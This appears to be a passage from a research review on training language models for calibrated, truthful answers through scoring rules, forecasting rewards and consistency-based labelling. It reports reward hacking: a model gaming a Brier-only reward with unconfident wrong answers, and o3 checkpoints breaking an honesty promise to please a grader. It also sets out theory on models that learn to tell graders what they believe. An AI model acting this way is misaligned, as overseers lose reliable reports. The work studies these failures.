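Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's answer has probability p of being right and it reports that confidence accurately, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, a wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score as well as a right one given with 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this failure in a small Qwen model trained on the Brier score alone, which achieved a nearly perfect score of 0.0001 by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence.

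Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions about short texts, many with some or all of the relevant paragraphs removed. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. With a reward for correctness alone, the model was 63.0% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had been 100% confident in every answer. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error was 0.03.

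### Calibration to a grader

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for matching whatever the grader counts as true. If a certain kind of health claim is true 30% of the time, but the grader marks it true 90% of the time and the model can't predict which claims the grader will reject, the model scores best by giving each claim a 90% probability of being true.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score from the grader | Expected Brier score from the facts |
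|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Training would push the model to report 90% confidence. Developers who measured calibration with the same grader would find no error, even though the model's confidence far exceeded its true accuracy. Reference answers copied from a mistaken majority would have this effect.

### Answers a machine can check

The result of a computation doesn't depend on what people believe. A program can refute Krestnikov's false rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, by trying a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, which gives 14 on the left and 10 on the right. For questions that a program can check in this way, machine checking is the best defence against a popular falsehood.

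In practice, such checks often rely on an answer key. Damani and colleagues also trained a model on 15,000 mathematics problems, using a program that recognises equivalent expressions. On mathematics tests, the calibration error was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the combined one. But the program compared each answer with a stored one, so a mistake in the key would have caused a mistake in the reward.

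Software tests cover only some of what a program should do, so a model can learn to pass them without doing the task properly. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

### Events that happen after the prediction

Forecasting questions have answers that did not exist when the training text was written, so a model can't succeed by repeating that text. If the event had turned out differently, the reward would have been different too. Truth-tracking requires this kind of dependence on facts, although the model still has to learn from the reward.

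*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and 100,000 generated ones. The prompts included headlines from before the forecast date, and the reward was the negative Brier score. The Brier score is enough by itself here because the model can't choose an easier claim to assess. On 1,265 later questions, the average score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 when the researchers combined seven forecasts. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market's prices scored 0.151. Always saying 50% would score 0.25.

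*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B had a 27% better Brier score and half the calibration error after similar training. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends the approach to agents that gather evidence before they forecast.

The effect of a reward also depends on how the training algorithm processes it. A standard method divides the rewards for each question by their spread, which weakens the large penalties for confident mistakes. In the Polymarket experiments, a model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%.

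The combined reward of Damani and colleagues can discourage guessing on open-ended questions, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 such questions from news articles for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. With the combined reward, their model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.05² = 0.0025, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". A second point for a correct answer raises the expected reward to 0.0525. With that change, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and its accuracy improved, and it could still say how unsure it was.

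Outcomes reach the grader through reports, which can introduce a shared error. Chandak and colleagues copied each answer from a news article. To check the data, they gave another model the same articles, and it answered 95% of the questions correctly. This check finds badly written questions but not false reports. They also tested the trained model on questions from different outlets, which would help expose one outlet's mistakes but not a false story that they had all published. Some events happen well before the news reports them, so a "forecast" may concern something already known. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that resolved questions may appear in a model's pretraining data, in which case the model could remember the answer.

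### The model's own consistency

Wen and colleagues avoided outside graders altogether. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, asks a pretrained model to label a set of claims as true or false, then searches for the labels that fit together best:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

The model calculates the probability of each label given all the other claims and their labels, and α sets the weight of these probabilities in the score. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds and revises labels to raise the score. The researchers then finetune the model on the resulting labels. Contrast-consistent search also uses consistency, but it doesn't require labels to predict one another.

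On TruthfulQA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 90.9% with this method, compared with 92.0% when trained on the correct labels and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. On the blog posts, the method scored 79.7%, while the annotators scored 60%. The method can therefore bring out knowledge that human labels would have obscured.

The TruthfulQA result is good evidence that a model's labels need not follow popular misconceptions. But many texts correct these famous misconceptions, and some of the labels can be guessed from the wording of the answers. Labels based on a false story would also predict one another if the story were consistent throughout the training text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods that seek such labels succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generates the data. This condition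 is least likely to hold where the training text is systematically wrong.

The method also has to find the right concept. Wen and colleagues asked a model to pick the better of two poems, where they had defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem didn't involve the sun.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked models which statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct. Nearly all the methods they tried produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. These methods included several probes and a less compute-intensive variant of coherence maximization, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its earlier labels. In another test,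 mentioning in the prompt that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points.

Consistent answers aren't a sign of firm knowledge either. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Answers were more stable if the model also knew related facts, and training for consistent answers across contexts made newly learned facts about 30% less brittle. But Xu and colleagues studied only questions that the model had answered correctly. A false belief with many consistent details might be just as stable, as Slocum and colleagues found with the beliefs they implanted.

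### Truthful and honest answers

The grader's limits matter most when a model has information that the grader lacks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer *truthful* if it matches the facts and *honest* if it is the value to which the model assigns the highest probability. For example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee repeats a linesman's mistaken call, the decision is honest but not truthful.

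Rewarding truthful answers should encourage honesty, because a model's best guess is also its best chance of being right. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two even coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information. But the reward depends on the grader's verdict, so a model could instead learn to give the answer that the grader would believe. They call such a model an *evaluation simulator* and prove two results about it:

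- If the grader makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every *robustly capable* model is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable model is one that would still get the highest possible reward however conditions changed.
- If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training can still produce an evaluation simulator. It gives the same answers as an honest model to every training question, so a method that looks only at performance has no reason to prefer the honest one.

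Random grading mistakes do less damage than predictable ones, just as errors without a pattern were easier to overcome than coherent ones in Krestnikov's experiments. If a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, the true answer still earns the highest expected reward. But if the reward depends on a reported probability, the best report for a statement that is certainly true would be 90%.

The theorems assume that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the model gives a single best guess instead of probabilities. The first result also requires that an answer affects nothing except the reward. The second result shows only that an evaluation simulator is possible, not that it is likely. This second result doesn't apply to training methods that examine a model's internal workings, or that favour honest models for some other reason.

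### Do models learn to follow the grader?

There is evidence that real models move in this direction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used synthetic document finetuning to make two copies of each version. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while company leaders value honesty. The other was trained on documents that swapped these preferences. Because the leaders always disagreed with the grader, a model could not have followed the grader out of a belief that the leaders wanted the same thing.

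In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' choices of programming style also followed the grader's preference more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. The average shift towards that preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points in an existing version of it whose training had taught it to cheat on tests.

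These experiments measured actions and coding style, so they don't show that a model would give a false answer because its grader believed it. If the tendency extended to factual questions, the model would behave like an evaluation simulator. It might have learned that broken mirrors are harmless and still answer that they bring bad luck when its grader is superstitious.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

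Computations and resolved forecasts cover only some of the questions people ask, so it matters whether training on them improves other answers. Improvements in calibration carry over to some extent. Damani and colleagues tested their models on six other sets of questions, about trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The average calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. Accuracy hardly changed. Training on forecasts also made Chandak and colleagues' model better calibrated on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

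All of these test questions had known answers, so the results show transfer from one checkable subject to another. A model that had learned to predict the answer key could do equally well.

Canavan and colleagues came closer to the harder case by training a probe on simple number comparisons and testing it on very different material. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe separated safe from malicious computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was only 0.67, and on the PolitiFact statements the probe followed political leaning, as most of the other methods did. When the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that no fact could settle, none of the methods trained without labels for these examples was much less confident about the opinions than about the solutions. The researchers could see these failures only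 because they had labels that the methods had not used, and they warn that a method could fail unnoticed in real use, where nobody has such labels.
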